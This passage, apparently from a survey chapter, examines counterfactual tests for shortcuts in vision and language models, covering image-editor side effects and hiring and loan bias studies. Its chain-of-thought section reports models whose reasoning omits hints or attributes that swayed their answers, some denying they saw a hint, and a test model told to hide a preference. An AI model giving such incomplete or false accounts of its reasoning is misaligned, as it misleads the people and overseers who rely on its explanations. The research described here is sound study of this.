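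This is the most direct evidence that expectation can override perception, but it comes from one small model. The classifier may have picked up traces of the editing as well as the leg. The full model was also right only 65.5% of the time at telling four plain rectangles from five, where there is no usual number to expect, so some of its failure must come from weak counting.

Another approach is to strengthen or weaken the expectation without changing the picture. Writing the subject's name, such as "Adidas", above the altered pictures lowered the five models' average accuracy from 17.1% to 12.6%. The name made the pictures no harder to see, so expectation is the likely reason. To weaken the expectation, Alzahrani and colleagues warned models that some images were altered and told them to count only what they saw. Accuracy rose by 4.3 points, to 53.8%. Yang and colleagues got a bigger improvement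 by asking models to describe possible misleading cues before answering. On the original photographs, Llama 3.2 11B rose from 35.5% to 50.0% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 37.9% to 51.6%, so these models could evidently get more out of the same photographs than they first did.

If perception is the problem, making the detail easier to see should help. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Seeing What Is Actually There* by giving models crops and enlargements of the altered part, without hinting at what had changed. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 did better, which suggests that they had missed some details, but several open models changed little or did worse. GPT-5's score had originally fallen from 78.3% on ordinary pictures to 46.7% on altered ones, but the size of that drop is less informative here because the prompts reminded the model of the usual fact before asking the question.

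Removing the background raised the 2025 models' accuracy on altered pictures from 17.1% to 38.1%, but this could be because a logo on its own is easier to inspect, because it has less of its usual context around it, or both. *CounterCount* separates these explanations somewhat better by keeping the counted parts sharp and blurring everything else. This helped by only 4.3 points, perhaps because models can still recognize the animal from a sharp leg or feather.

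Alzahrani and colleagues also intervened inside 14 open models to give more weight to the parts of the picture that contained the counted objects. Accuracy rose by 3.3 points even though this added no new information, so the models had been underusing some of the information they already had, as the team concludes. But the gain was small compared with the 42-point accuracy gap between ordinary and altered pictures, even though the team had picked the best of 12 settings for each model. The experiment therefore accounts for only a small part of the failure.

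The models also gave the usual count for about two-thirds of pictures with a part missing, compared with 22 to 36% of those with a part added. Either cause could produce this difference, because a missing leg leaves nothing in the picture to notice and also makes it easier for a model to fill in what it expects.

Both causes still occur in the models of late 2026. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which tests intuitive judgements about pictures, attributes 53% of 8,573 failed attempts to errors in visual perception. *HumanSightBench* (2026) gives an example of the other cause among failures shared by GPT-6 Astra and three other leading models. Asked to copy the text in a picture, a model detected a misspelled word but wrote the correct spelling. This shows that a model can perceive a detail and still give the expected answer, but one example doesn't show how often this happens.

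## How can a generator's side effects pass for a shortcut?

Most side effects of an edit are harder to see than a fifth leg on a dog. A generator that removes a chest drain may also smooth the lung behind it. If the model's prediction then changes, either edit could be the cause.

Suppose the intended change shifts the target model's score by a, and everything else the generator altered shifts it by s. If these effects add up, the tester measures a + s. When a is zero and s is not, the tester finds a shortcut that doesn't exist. When a and s have opposite signs, the tester can miss a real one. For example, removing the drain might lower the score for a collapsed lung by 0.2 while the smoothing raises it by 0.2, so the tester measures no effect.

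Side effects of image edits fall into four groups, which can overlap.

| Side effect | How it can create a false shortcut | How it can hide a real one |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact: a trace of the generator that is no part of the intended change | Blur where the drain used to be lowers the score | A faint outline of the drain remains, and the model still detects it |
| Off-manifold image: a picture unlike anything in the real data | The model responds erratically to an unfamiliar picture | The disease looks so extreme that the drain no longer makes a difference |
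| Entanglement: other attributes change along with the intended one | Removing the drain also removes the collapsed lung | A face edit adds earrings, which offset the effect of skin colour |
| Loss of identity: the picture now shows a different subject | The new subject differs in a feature that the model uses correctly | Random differences between subjects drown out a small effect |

### Artifacts that a checking model misses

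The controls in earlier sections (plain reconstruction, pairs edited in opposite directions, and a second model trained on better data) catch some artifacts, but all three can miss an artifact that appears only with one particular edit. The surest way to find it is to compare the edited picture with the true counterfactual, the picture a perfect edit would have produced.

Stanley, Vigneshwaran and colleagues (2025) made this possible by simulating brain scans in *Synthetic Ground Truth Counterfactuals for Comprehensive Evaluation of Causal Generative Models*. Their software deformed a template brain to create 2,002 artificial people, and drew each person with and without a small deformation in one fold of the brain. They then trained two editors to add the deformation. One, MACAW, converts images to codes through reversible steps. The other, a hierarchical variational autoencoder (HVAE),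 compresses an image into codes at several levels of detail and redraws it from them.

If z is the true change in the pixels and z̃ is the change the editor made, the team calculates

E = (z̃ · z) / ‖z‖² and A = √( ‖z̃‖² − E² × ‖z‖² ).

E is 1 when the editor makes the intended change by the right amount. A is the size of all its other changes, and should be zero.

Real scans have no true counterfactual to compare against, so researchers usually train a classifier to check for the intended change. In this test, such a classifier found the deformation in 98.0% of MACAW's images and 83.9% of the HVAE's. A tester relying on it would choose MACAW, but the comparison with the true images favoured the HVAE. In the team's example, MACAW had altered the whole brain, while the HVAE had added the deformation and one stray pixel. The classifier also missed the deformation in some HVAE images where E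 was close to 1.

MACAW made larger unintended changes to brains that were far from average, so a tester who used it could conclude that a target model is unreliable on unusual patients when those changes caused the errors. The results show that the usual check can rank editors in the wrong order, but they come from two editors and one simulated deformation, so they can't show how often this happens with real scans.

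### Attributes that grow stronger

An editor can also exaggerate attributes it was supposed to leave unchanged. Xia, Roschewitz and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating attribute amplification in counterfactual image generation*, call this attribute amplification. They trained an HVAE on 62,336 chest X-rays to change a patient's race or sex, or to add or remove fluid around the lungs. At first, the editor often failed to make the requested change. Earlier researchers had solved this problem by adding a training stage that adjusts the editor so that fixed classifiers give its edited pictures the right labels.

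The extra stage made the edits work but had a side effect. The table shows how well classifiers trained on real X-rays recognised each attribute before and after editing (AUC, in per cent). "Corrected" is the team's own version of the extra stage.

| X-rays | Race | Sex | Fluid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 93.8 | 99.6 | 94.2 |
| Sex changed, usual extra stage | 97.1 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| Sex changed, corrected | 93.3 | 99.7 | 94.5 |
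| Fluid changed, usual extra stage | 97.3 | 99.7 | 97.9 |
| Fluid changed, corrected | 93.8 | 99.6 | 98.1 |

Changing a patient's sex in an X-ray shouldn't make fluid easier to recognise than it is in real X-rays. With the usual extra stage, the change did make fluid easier to recognise, because patients with fluid came out looking sicker and patients without it came out looking healthier.

The labels caused the problem. Suppose an X-ray shows a little fluid, and the classifier gives fluid a probability of 0.65. The image is labelled "fluid", which counts as 1. The training penalty is −ln p, which falls from 0.43 at a probability of 0.65 to 0.05 at 0.95, so the editor can reduce the penalty by drawing more fluid, even when the tester only asked for a change of race. Xia and colleagues corrected this by using the original 0.65 as the target for any attribute that the edit should not affect,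 so that drawing more fluid increases the penalty.

In a shortcut test, amplification could make a target model that ignores the patient's sex appear to respond to it, or hide the shortcut in a model that does use sex. Suppose changing the patient's sex lowers the model's score for fluid by 1 on the logit scale. A probability of 0.65 would fall to 0.41, and the decision would flip. But if the editor has also drawn enough extra fluid to raise the probability to 0.90, the same shortcut would lower it only to 0.77, and the decision would stay the same.

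The exaggerated images were also off-manifold. When the team trained a classifier on sex-edited X-rays and tested it on real ones, its AUC for sex was only 79.6%, compared with 99.6% for a classifier trained on real X-rays. Yet the classifier trained on real X-rays had identified the edited sex almost perfectly. A classifier's high score on edited images is therefore poor evidence that they resemble real ones. The correction raised the AUC from 79.6% to 90.0%, still well below 99.6%.

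Diffusion editors can amplify attributes without this extra stage. Many of them, like RadEdit, multiply the effect of their instructions while they draw. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, explain that a strength of ω makes the generator favour images in proportion to

p(image) × p(attributes | image)^ω.

Suppose two pictures are otherwise equally likely, but the label "fluid" has a probability of 0.95 for one and 0.65 for the other. The generator is 1.5 times as likely to produce the clearer case at ω = 1, and 3.1 times as likely at ω = 3. Because the instructions list both sex and fluid, a tester who raises ω to make a change of sex more visible also gets more fluid. The paper gives each group of attributes its own strength, so that the tester can raise it only for the group being edited. This reduced the side effects in both photographs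 and medical images, but it requires a list of the attributes that should stay fixed.

### When the edit changes the patient

Even an editor that keeps every listed attribute fixed can turn the subject into someone else. Posada, Karbole and colleagues measured this on cross-sectional retinal scans in *When the Edit Changes the Patient* (August 2026). In a chest X-ray, the bones, heart outline and lung shape all help identify a person and are hard to alter by accident. Identity in a retinal scan depends on subtler features, such as blood vessels and the thickness of thin tissue layers.

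The team used 43,165 scans of 6,157 eyes from patients with age-related macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. Some patients had returned for up to seven years, so the dataset included real before-and-after scans of the same eye. A vision-language model described each scan, and each edit redrew one scan to match the description of another from the same eye.

The team adapted one medical image generator to retinal scans and combined it with three editing methods. SDEdit adds noise to the scan, then removes it, guided by the new description. Prompt-to-Prompt reuses the original scan's attention maps, as *LANCE* does. InstructPix2Pix needs extra training, which the team did on pairs of real scans of the same eye taken at different times. The team did not test mask-based methods because the disease often changes several layers across the whole scan.

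To measure identity, they trained a network to decide whether two scans show the same eye. They set its threshold so that it would wrongly match different eyes at most 0.1% of the time. They also excluded cases where it failed to match two real scans of the same eye, since its result on an edited scan would then mean little. A second network, which predicted the patient's sex, provided a weaker check.

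Finally, four clinically trained readers each judged 240 pairs of scans without knowing which method had made them. There were 60 pairs for each method and 60 pairs of real scans, and in half of each group both scans came from the same eye.

All three methods produced realistic scans with similar editing success, but they differed sharply in how well they preserved identity. When the team chose SDEdit's settings only for realism and editing success, the readers judged the edited scan to show a different eye more often than the same eye. With the other two methods, the readers did about as well as they did on real pairs. InstructPix2Pix preserved identity best overall.

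Stronger edits lost more identity with every method, and even small edits could lose a lot. But when the team also considered identity when choosing the settings, SDEdit and Prompt-to-Prompt preserved it better and lost little realism or editing success.

The evidence on identity is stronger than the evidence that the methods edit equally well. The same-eye network had an F1 score of 0.97 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect), and the readers agreed with it about SDEdit. The network that checked the stage of the disease had an F1 score of only 0.57, and 26% of the test cases involved a change of stage. The reader study was also small, with 30 pairs per method in which the correct answer was "same eye".

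Posada and colleagues did not test a target model for shortcuts, but losing identity would undermine such a test in two ways. If an edit meant to change the patient's apparent sex also thins a layer of the retina, a model that correctly uses the layer's thickness will seem to rely on sex. Random changes of identity also remove the main advantage of paired images. If a model's scores have variance σ² and the two scores in each pair have correlation ρ,

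variance of the difference = 2σ² × (1 − ρ).

With a good copy, ρ might be 0.9, which gives a variance of 0.2σ². If the copy is effectively another person's eye, ρ is close to zero and the variance is about 2σ². The tester then needs about ten times as many pairs to detect the same effect.

### Checking the editor on coloured digits

Composition, effectiveness and reversibility, the three checks from the first section, can reveal many of these problems. Let f(x, a, a*) be the result when an editor changes an attribute of image x from a to a*. Then

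composition: f(x, a, a) should equal x;

effectiveness: a detector should find a* in f(x, a, a*);

reversibility: f( f(x, a, a*), a*, a ) should equal x.

Monteiro and colleagues tried the checks on handwritten digits, each in a single colour. The editor had to change the digit, say from 3 to 7, without changing its colour. The first and last columns of the table measure how far the pixels end up from the original.

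| Editor | Empty edit | Correct digit after edit | Colour error after edit | Edit and its reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the original picture | 0 | 10.5% | 1.4 | 0 |
| Draws a new digit and ignores the original | 19.0 | 97.1% | 1.3 | 19.0 |
| VAE trained on randomly coloured digits | 6.3 | 97.2% | 1.5 | 8.1 |
| Same VAE, trained with a typical colour for each digit | 11.2 | 94.7% | 14.2 | 13.3 |
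| Same as above, but with 1% of digits randomly coloured and the data rebalanced | 6.5 | 97.8% | 3.1 | 8.4 |

An editor that changes nothing passes two of the three checks perfectly. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) therefore argues that the checks can show one editor is better than another only if it does better on all three.

The fourth editor is the most likely to mislead a shortcut test. It produces the right digit 94.7% of the time, so it looks successful if the tester checks only the digit, but it also changes the colour. A target model that relied only on colour would then change its answer along with the digit, and the tester would wrongly conclude that it recognises shapes. The last row shows a possible remedy, in which exceptions in 1% of the training data, resampled to give them more weight, removed most of the entanglement.

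The detector can inherit the same bias. When Monteiro and colleagues trained the digit detector on data where colour usually matched the digit, its accuracy on randomly coloured digits fell from 99.2% to 90.7%. Rebalancing the data raised it to 96.7%. For this reason, *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) calls effectiveness the hardest of the three properties to measure without bias. It also suggests a test that needs no detector, in which two attributes are changed one after the other, then both at once, and the pictures are compared. Balakrishnan and colleagues had people label their generated faces partly because a classifier's biases could have affected the edits.

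In *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation*, Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues (2024) applied such measures to a VAE, an HVAE and a GAN on digits, faces and brain scans. They added measures of realism and of how little each edit changed, but left out reversibility because some edits can't be undone. For example, once an editor has removed a pair of glasses, the new picture doesn't show what they looked like.

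The HVAE did best on most measures. After an empty edit of a brain scan, its pixel error was 3.4, compared with 18.9 for the VAE and 24.3 for the GAN. The VAE blurred the scans, while the GAN kept them sharp but distorted the grey and white matter, which a tester without medical training might miss. In one example, the GAN enlarged the brain's fluid-filled ventricles when it was supposed to shrink them.

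On faces with four linked attributes, the GAN produced the most realistic pictures, but they lost the person's identity and changed the background. As in the retinal study, a realistic picture may still be a poor counterfactual.

The HVAE's results on faces need some caution because the model did not make the requested changes until the team added the same extra training stage that causes amplification in chest X-rays. Some of its high effectiveness may therefore come from exaggerated attributes. The main comparison also included no diffusion models, which most of the recent tests in earlier sections use.

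### Should ageing a face also turn the hair grey?

All of these checks depend on knowing what the edited picture should look like, which we sometimes cannot determine from the data. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (Pan and Bareinboim, 2024) illustrates this with an edit that makes a young face old.

Their numbers are easiest to follow with 100 young people, 20 of whom have grey hair, and 100 old people, 40 of whom have grey hair. An editor ages the 80 young people whose hair isn't grey. How many of them should turn grey?

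| Assumption | How many of the 80 turn grey |
|---|---|
| Grey hair has separate, unrelated causes in youth and in old age | 32 |
| Ageing can turn hair grey but never reverses it | 20 |
| Ageing has no effect, and something else made the old people in the photographs greyer | 0 |

Under the first assumption, each person has a 40% chance of being grey when old, whatever their hair was like before. Under the second, the 20 people who were already grey stay grey, so another 20 must turn grey to reach 40. All three assumptions fit the photographs exactly, and more photographs of the same kind wouldn't help to choose between them.

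We know from experience that ageing turns hair grey, which rules out the third assumption but not the other two. If nothing else links age to hair colour, the answer must lie between 20 and 40, because at least 20 people must turn grey to raise the total from 20 to 40, and no more than 40 can be grey in the end. Pan and Bareinboim prove more generally that images and labels almost never determine the correct counterfactual picture, even with a correct diagram of what causes what. Their method has the user list the features that matter and keeps the edits within the possible range for those features. For gender the range is a single value, because ageing doesn't change it.

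How much this matters for a shortcut test depends on what the tester wants to know. To find out how a prediction would change as a person aged, the tester has to decide how much grey hair to add, and the result will depend on that decision. But a tester who only wants to know whether the model uses grey hair can recolour the hair and keep the apparent age fixed. This doesn't require a theory of ageing, as long as the edited picture really does change the hair colour and leave the apparent age the same.

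The two aims can require different editors. Melistas and colleagues give a bald young person as an example of an edit that ignores cause and effect. Such a picture, like the bearded women that C-VCE rarely drew, can help find shortcuts, but it is also more likely to be off-manifold.

### Dark patches on women's chins

One published edit is hard to classify as either a side effect or a discovery. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used ACE, the 2023 search method, to change an age classifier's decision from "young" to "old". ACE drew dark patches on some women's chins. Qiao and colleagues call the patches an artifact caused by the correlation between beards and age among the men in the photographs.

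That correlation could have affected the picture through either model. The diffusion model may have learned that older faces often have beards and turned some harmless shading into stubble. Or the classifier may have learned to treat a dark chin as a sign of age, in which case ACE found a real shortcut.

The second route seems more likely, because ACE follows the classifier's gradient and nothing else in the method pushes a face towards "old". But the patches could also be an adversarial pattern.

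Another result in the same paper gives modest support to the shortcut explanation. Qiao and colleagues' own method, CECAS, penalises changes to features that correlate with the label but do not cause it. When they increased this penalty for a smile classifier, fewer decisions flipped, and they concluded that shortcuts had driven many of the earlier flips. But this was a different classifier, and almost any extra restriction makes decisions harder to flip.

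On high-resolution faces, CECAS flipped 96% of the age classifier's decisions, compared with 63% for ACE. The classifier evidently doesn't need a dark chin to label a face "old", but it may still use one. CECAS is designed to avoid changing such features. This may make its explanations more useful to people, but it makes CECAS a poor tool for finding shortcuts.

To settle the question, a tester has to separate the effect of the patches from the effect of the editor used to add them. Weng and colleagues did this for pacemakers, and the same design would work here.

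| Experiment | If the classifier uses dark chins | If the editor added the patches by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Darken the chins in unedited photographs of young women, and darken their foreheads equally as a control | The chin raises the score for "old" more than the forehead does | The chin has no more effect than the forehead |
| Remove only the patches from ACE's edited pictures | The score moves back towards "young" | The score hardly changes |
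| Run ACE on a classifier trained on faces where beards are equally common at every age | The patches mostly disappear | The patches remain |

The results could also be mixed. If ACE's exact patches raise the score but realistic stubble of the same darkness does not, the patches are probably adversarial. If ACE still adds the patches when used with the balanced classifier, but darkening the chin still changes the original classifier's score, the editor has a side effect and the classifier has a shortcut. Real photographs of young men with and without beards could then show whether the shortcut causes mistakes outside the test.

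## How does rewriting an input reveal what a language model leaves unsaid?

Changes to a text are easier to check than changes to a face because the tester can read exactly which words differ. Like vision-language models, language models can explain their answers, and many write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning doesn't always list everything that affected the decision, so a tester can't rely on it alone to find shortcuts.

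But the reasoning is an output of the model, not a log of its computation. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, compare it to lossy compression, because a computation spread across a whole network has to fit into a sequence of sentences. An influence may also be too slight to show in any one sentence. *Thought Branches* (2025) considers the possibility that a hint acts as a small bias that builds up during the reasoning. For a judgement call, such as whether a résumé deserves an interview, a model can produce plausible reasons for either decision.

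The tester compares the model's decisions on two versions of an input that differ in one attribute, then checks whether either explanation cites that attribute. If the attribute shifts decisions but the explanations don't give it as a reason, it is an unverbalized influence.

### Hints in exam questions

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues added misleading features to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the answers or an answer credited to an authority. These features swayed the models' answers, but the models' explanations never mentioned them. Young summarises this early demonstration in *Lie to Me* (2026).

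In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length before answering. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, including an expert's opinion and an answer key in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Explanations that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reasoning models that used a hint in a question while denying they had seen one.

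Young repeated the test on 12 openly available models with 498 questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer and counted as influential if the model switched to that answer. The share of these cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. This share also depended on the hint and on how Young measured acknowledgement. In one method, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The other used a keyword search first and left only the unclear cases to three language models.

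| Hint | Influenced answers | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in the metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer obtained without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

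The professor's row shows how much the definition matters. Nearly all the explanations mentioned the professor, but only about half seemed to treat the opinion as a reason. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, compared with 39% in 2025. Young suggests the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judging was more lenient.

Some of the influenced answers may also have changed by chance. Young's sixth hint only moved the target answer to the top of the list, and models switched to that answer in 186 of 5,976 cases, or 3%. Switching at the same rate would explain over a quarter of the 650 cases in the first row, and in those cases the reasoning would not have left out any influence.

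The result also depends on which text the tester reads. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) used a keyword search on 10,506 responses that had been influenced by a hint. In 55.4%, the hint appeared in the model's thinking but not in its final answer, and in 11.8% it appeared in neither. A tester who reads only the final answers would therefore miss the hint's influence in most of these responses.

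Zaman and Srivastava object that leaving out a hint may make an explanation incomplete without making it false. They sampled many responses to each question and estimated how often at least one of k responses mentioned the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the estimate reached nearly 90% for one small model at k = 16, but stayed below 50% for two others. Even the high figure is compatible with rare mentions. If each response has a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. The objection is a good reason not to call every omission deceptive, but a rejected applicant who receives a single explanation may still not learn what influenced the decision.

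### The same résumé under different names

Hints are artificial, and an explicit hint may be easier for a model to report than an association it learned in training. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested for influences that nobody had planted. They took real IT résumés, changed the names to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and asked models whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

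With a simple prompt, the instructions worked, and interview rates hardly differed between groups. The researchers then made the prompt more realistic by adding the employer's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or by telling the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, with Black candidates ahead of white ones and women ahead of men. For Mistral Small 24B, the racial difference rose from 2 points to 11. Removing phrases about diversity from Meta's description left the differences about the same, so those phrases were not the main cause.

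Asking for reasoning did not reliably help. With Meta's description and a plain yes-or-no answer, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial differences of 6 to 9 points. These disappeared when the models had to reason first, but differences returned when the prompt also demanded the top 10%. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the place of Claude 4 Sonnet in that last test, because the newer model rejected nearly everyone.)

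In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet, using extended reasoning, chose Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. Its decision flipped on 63 résumés, and none of its explanations for those decisions cited race or gender. Such mentions are therefore rare, though with only 63 cases the true rate could be as high as about 5%.

Removing names is not enough to prevent the effect. In another test, the researchers anonymised the résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. Some models favoured candidates from Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown or Emory. A college also suggests prestige and region, so the researchers looked for evidence inside the models. They found a direction u that separated Black from white applicants in the models' internal numbers, using a different set of invented scenarios. They then replaced each internal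 state v with

v′ = v − (v · u − b) × u,

where b is the midpoint between the two groups. They did the same for gender. This greatly reduced the preference for the historically Black colleges, which suggests that the models had inferred race from the college. In the name tests, the edit usually brought the differences below 1 point. It cost between 0.1 and 3.7 points on a general knowledge test.

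### Letting a program propose the attributes

Karvonen and Marks chose in advance to test race and gender. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline that proposes its own attributes to test, which they call concepts. They ran it on seven models and three tasks: screening 1,336 résumés, deciding whether to approve 2,500 invented loan applications, and deciding whether to admit 1,500 invented students.

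The pipeline sorts the inputs into ten groups of similar texts and gives three texts from each group to a language model, o3. This model suggests attributes that might sway a biased human, without access to any of the target model's decisions. For each attribute, o3 also writes one instruction for strengthening it and one for weakening or reversing it. A cheaper model then produces a pair of texts, one from each instruction.

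Next, a third model rates up to 100 pairs per attribute for side effects. The pipeline keeps an attribute only if at least three-quarters of its pairs look free of them, and 235 of 556 attributes failed. Résumé length failed because the shortened résumés had lost real achievements, so a preference for the longer version could be reasonable. A human also rated 75 pairs, and 80% of those ratings were within one point of the model's on a five-point scale.

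The pipeline also drops any attribute that the target model already cites in more than 30% of its ordinary responses, since that influence is no secret. It tests the rest. Let M(x) be 1 if the target model accepts input x and 0 if it rejects it, and let x⁺ and x⁻ be the versions with the attribute strengthened and weakened. The pairs on which the decision differs, called discordant pairs, fall into two sets:

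D⁺ = { x : M(x⁺) = 1 and M(x⁻) = 0 },

D⁻ = { x : M(x⁺) = 0 and M(x⁻) = 1 }.

The attribute is an unverbalized influence if the sizes of D⁺ and D⁻ differ by more than chance would explain and the reasoning cites the attribute in at most 30% of the discordant pairs. Stating that religion was not a factor counts as citing it, but merely repeating that an applicant is Hindu does not.

### Counting the flips

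The first condition uses McNemar's test, which statisticians designed for paired yes-or-no results. Suppose a tester has 2,000 loan applications, each with and without a sentence about volunteering, and gets these made-up results:

| | Approved without the sentence | Rejected without the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved with the sentence** | 900 | 110 |
| **Rejected with the sentence** | 50 | 940 |

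The sentence raises the approval rate from 47.5% to 50.5%, an effect of 3 percentage points. The 1,840 pairs with matching decisions give no evidence about its direction. If the sentence had no effect, the other 160 should split about evenly, like coin tosses. With b = 110 and c = 50,

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = 60² / 160 = 22.5,

and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about twice in a million tries. Had the flips split 400 to 340, the effect would still be 3 points, but χ² would be only 4.9 and the probability about 3%.

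A probability of 3% is weak evidence when a program tests dozens of attributes. With 80 harmless attributes and the usual 5% threshold, we would expect four false alarms, and the chance of at least one would be 98% if the tests were independent. The pipeline therefore divides 5% by the number of attributes, which is called the Bonferroni correction. With 80 attributes, the threshold is 0.0625%. The first result is well below this threshold, but the second is above it.

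To save money, the pipeline starts with 200 pairs per attribute and adds more in stages. Repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm, so the pipeline uses a stricter threshold early on. With a quarter of the data, a result must be twice as many standard errors from zero as with all of it. The pipeline also drops attributes that have less than a 1% chance of reaching significance. Together, these rules cut the cost by about a third.

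### What the seven models left out

| Task | Favoured attribute | Models, out of seven | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Female | 5 | 2.8–5.1 |
| Hiring | Black, or a name that suggests it | 5 | 2.7–5.1 |
| Hiring | Spanish language skills | 1 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Female | 5 | 1.5–2.8 |
| Loans | Fluent English | 3 | 2.1–4.8 |
| Loans | Formal tone | 2 | 3.3–4.4 |
| Loans | Ethnic minority | 2 | 2.0–6.0 |
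| Loans | Minority religion | 1 | 3.7 |
| Admissions | Female | 3 | 2.6–6.0 |
| Admissions | Ethnic minority | 4 | 2.6–5.8 |

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3. All date from 2025, so the figures don't describe the leading models of late 2026. Every gender effect favoured women and every racial effect favoured minorities, but many of these results come from different wordings of the same test. In hiring, for example, the pipeline tested gender in six ways, by changing names, pronouns or job titles.

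In the religion test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved one loan application and rejected another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. It explained the rejection by treating the applicant's debts as an insurmountable problem, but in approving the other application it found that good credit outweighed the same debts. It did not give religion as a reason for either decision. The model cited religion in its reasoning for 12.4% of all the flipped decisions in this test.

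Another pair of applications described a janitor with an income of $156,564, an odd combination in the invented data. When the applicant was Caucasian, Claude treated the income in its reasoning as a sign of possible fraud and rejected the loan. When he was African American, Claude described the same income as strong and approved the loan.

A single pair can't prove that the attribute caused the flip. The researchers sampled each response with some randomness, so even two identical applications could get different decisions, and rewording can also change some decisions. For Claude's ethnicity test, the published effect (6.0 points over 1,490 pairs) and p-value imply about 150 flips, roughly 120 in favour of the minority version and 30 against. If the 30 were due to chance, about 30 of the 120 probably were too. The uneven split is strong evidence that ethnicity influenced the decisions, but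 nobody can tell which applicants were affected.

Arcuschin and colleagues report that only 67% of their 52 effects have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero. This figure understates the evidence, because their method treats the two groups as independent and ignores the pairing. For Claude's ethnicity test, the published interval runs from 2.7 to 9.3 points, but an interval that uses the pairing would run from about 4.4 to 7.6.

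The effect sizes need more caution because they are more likely to be too high than too low. When a test has limited power, the effects that pass it tend to be those that chance has exaggerated. The team calls its effects lower bounds because the strict tests suppress borderline findings. That strictness probably makes the list of effects incomplete, but it doesn't imply that the listed sizes are too low.

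The researchers also tested nine hiring attributes on Gemma 3 12B, rewriting the résumés three times, and the direction of each effect stayed the same. The four attributes that the pipeline had flagged in earlier runs had an average effect of 1.6 points, compared with 2.0 for the five it had not flagged, such as Microsoft Office skills. A flag therefore shows that an attribute's influence passed the tests in a particular run, but not that it matters more than unflagged attributes.

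### Checking the reasoning check

To test the whole pipeline, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour certain loan applicants. In 40 cases, they also told it to hide this preference from its reasoning, and the pipeline detected 34 of the hidden influences, getting the direction right each time. In another 40, they told the model to state its preference openly, and the pipeline correctly excluded them all. This is a useful positive control, but the hidden instructions were to "always" approve one group and reject the other, and influences of 3 points are much harder to detect.

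A language model also judges whether the reasoning cites an attribute. It agreed with two human annotators on 84 of 100 examples, and most of its mistakes were finding a citation where the humans found none. These mistakes are therefore more likely to make the pipeline miss an unverbalized influence than falsely report one.

An attribute can influence a model's decisions and still be missing from the list of unverbalized influences, because the pipeline excludes attributes that the model's reasoning openly discusses. In hiring, moving a candidate's address to the employer's city raised one model's acceptance rate by 20 points, but the pipeline excluded this because the reasoning discussed location. In admissions, the pipeline found no unverbalized influences for Grok, partly because Grok's reasoning mentioned race so often. It cited one racial attribute in 67.5% of ordinary responses, compared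 with 6% for GPT-4.1. Grok's explanations are more informative than GPT-4.1's, but its decisions may depend on race just as much.

On the loan task, training a model to reason did not seem to make it more likely to state what influenced its decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model built on the same base. Each had three unverbalized influences, and the pipeline excluded about 97% of the significant attributes for both models because they cited those attributes in their reasoning. In earlier research with artificial hints, however, reasoning models acknowledged the hints 59% of the time, against 7% for ordinary models. The results may differ because a hint is an explicit sentence that the model can quote, while a learned association is harder to put into words.

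### A systematic influence may not be unfair

Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic shift in decisions. They leave it to others to judge whether the shift is unfair, which a paired test doesn't measure. Most people would object if religion affected a loan decision. Fluent English is harder to judge, since it may be relevant to some jobs but is weak evidence of whether someone will repay a loan. In hiring, one model's acceptance rate rose by 21.5 points with better English, and its reasoning mentioned the language in 79% of cases. In loans, English had a smaller effect that the reasoning rarely mentioned. Whether the reasoning mentions an attribute doesn't show whether using it is fair.

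Spanish is a less clear case. QwQ-32B favoured Spanish speakers for a job at Meta that did not require the language. The researchers then tried four languages on four other models, with 200 pairs each. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points in all four, while French and German had almost no effect. This suggests the models may respond to ethnic associations as well as language skills. However, Mandarin also had a large effect in one model, and none of these results passed the full pipeline.

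The cause of the preference for women and minorities is also uncertain. The researchers suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for discrimination, but they have no direct evidence for this. Testing it would require comparing models before and after that training.

### Training can widen the differences

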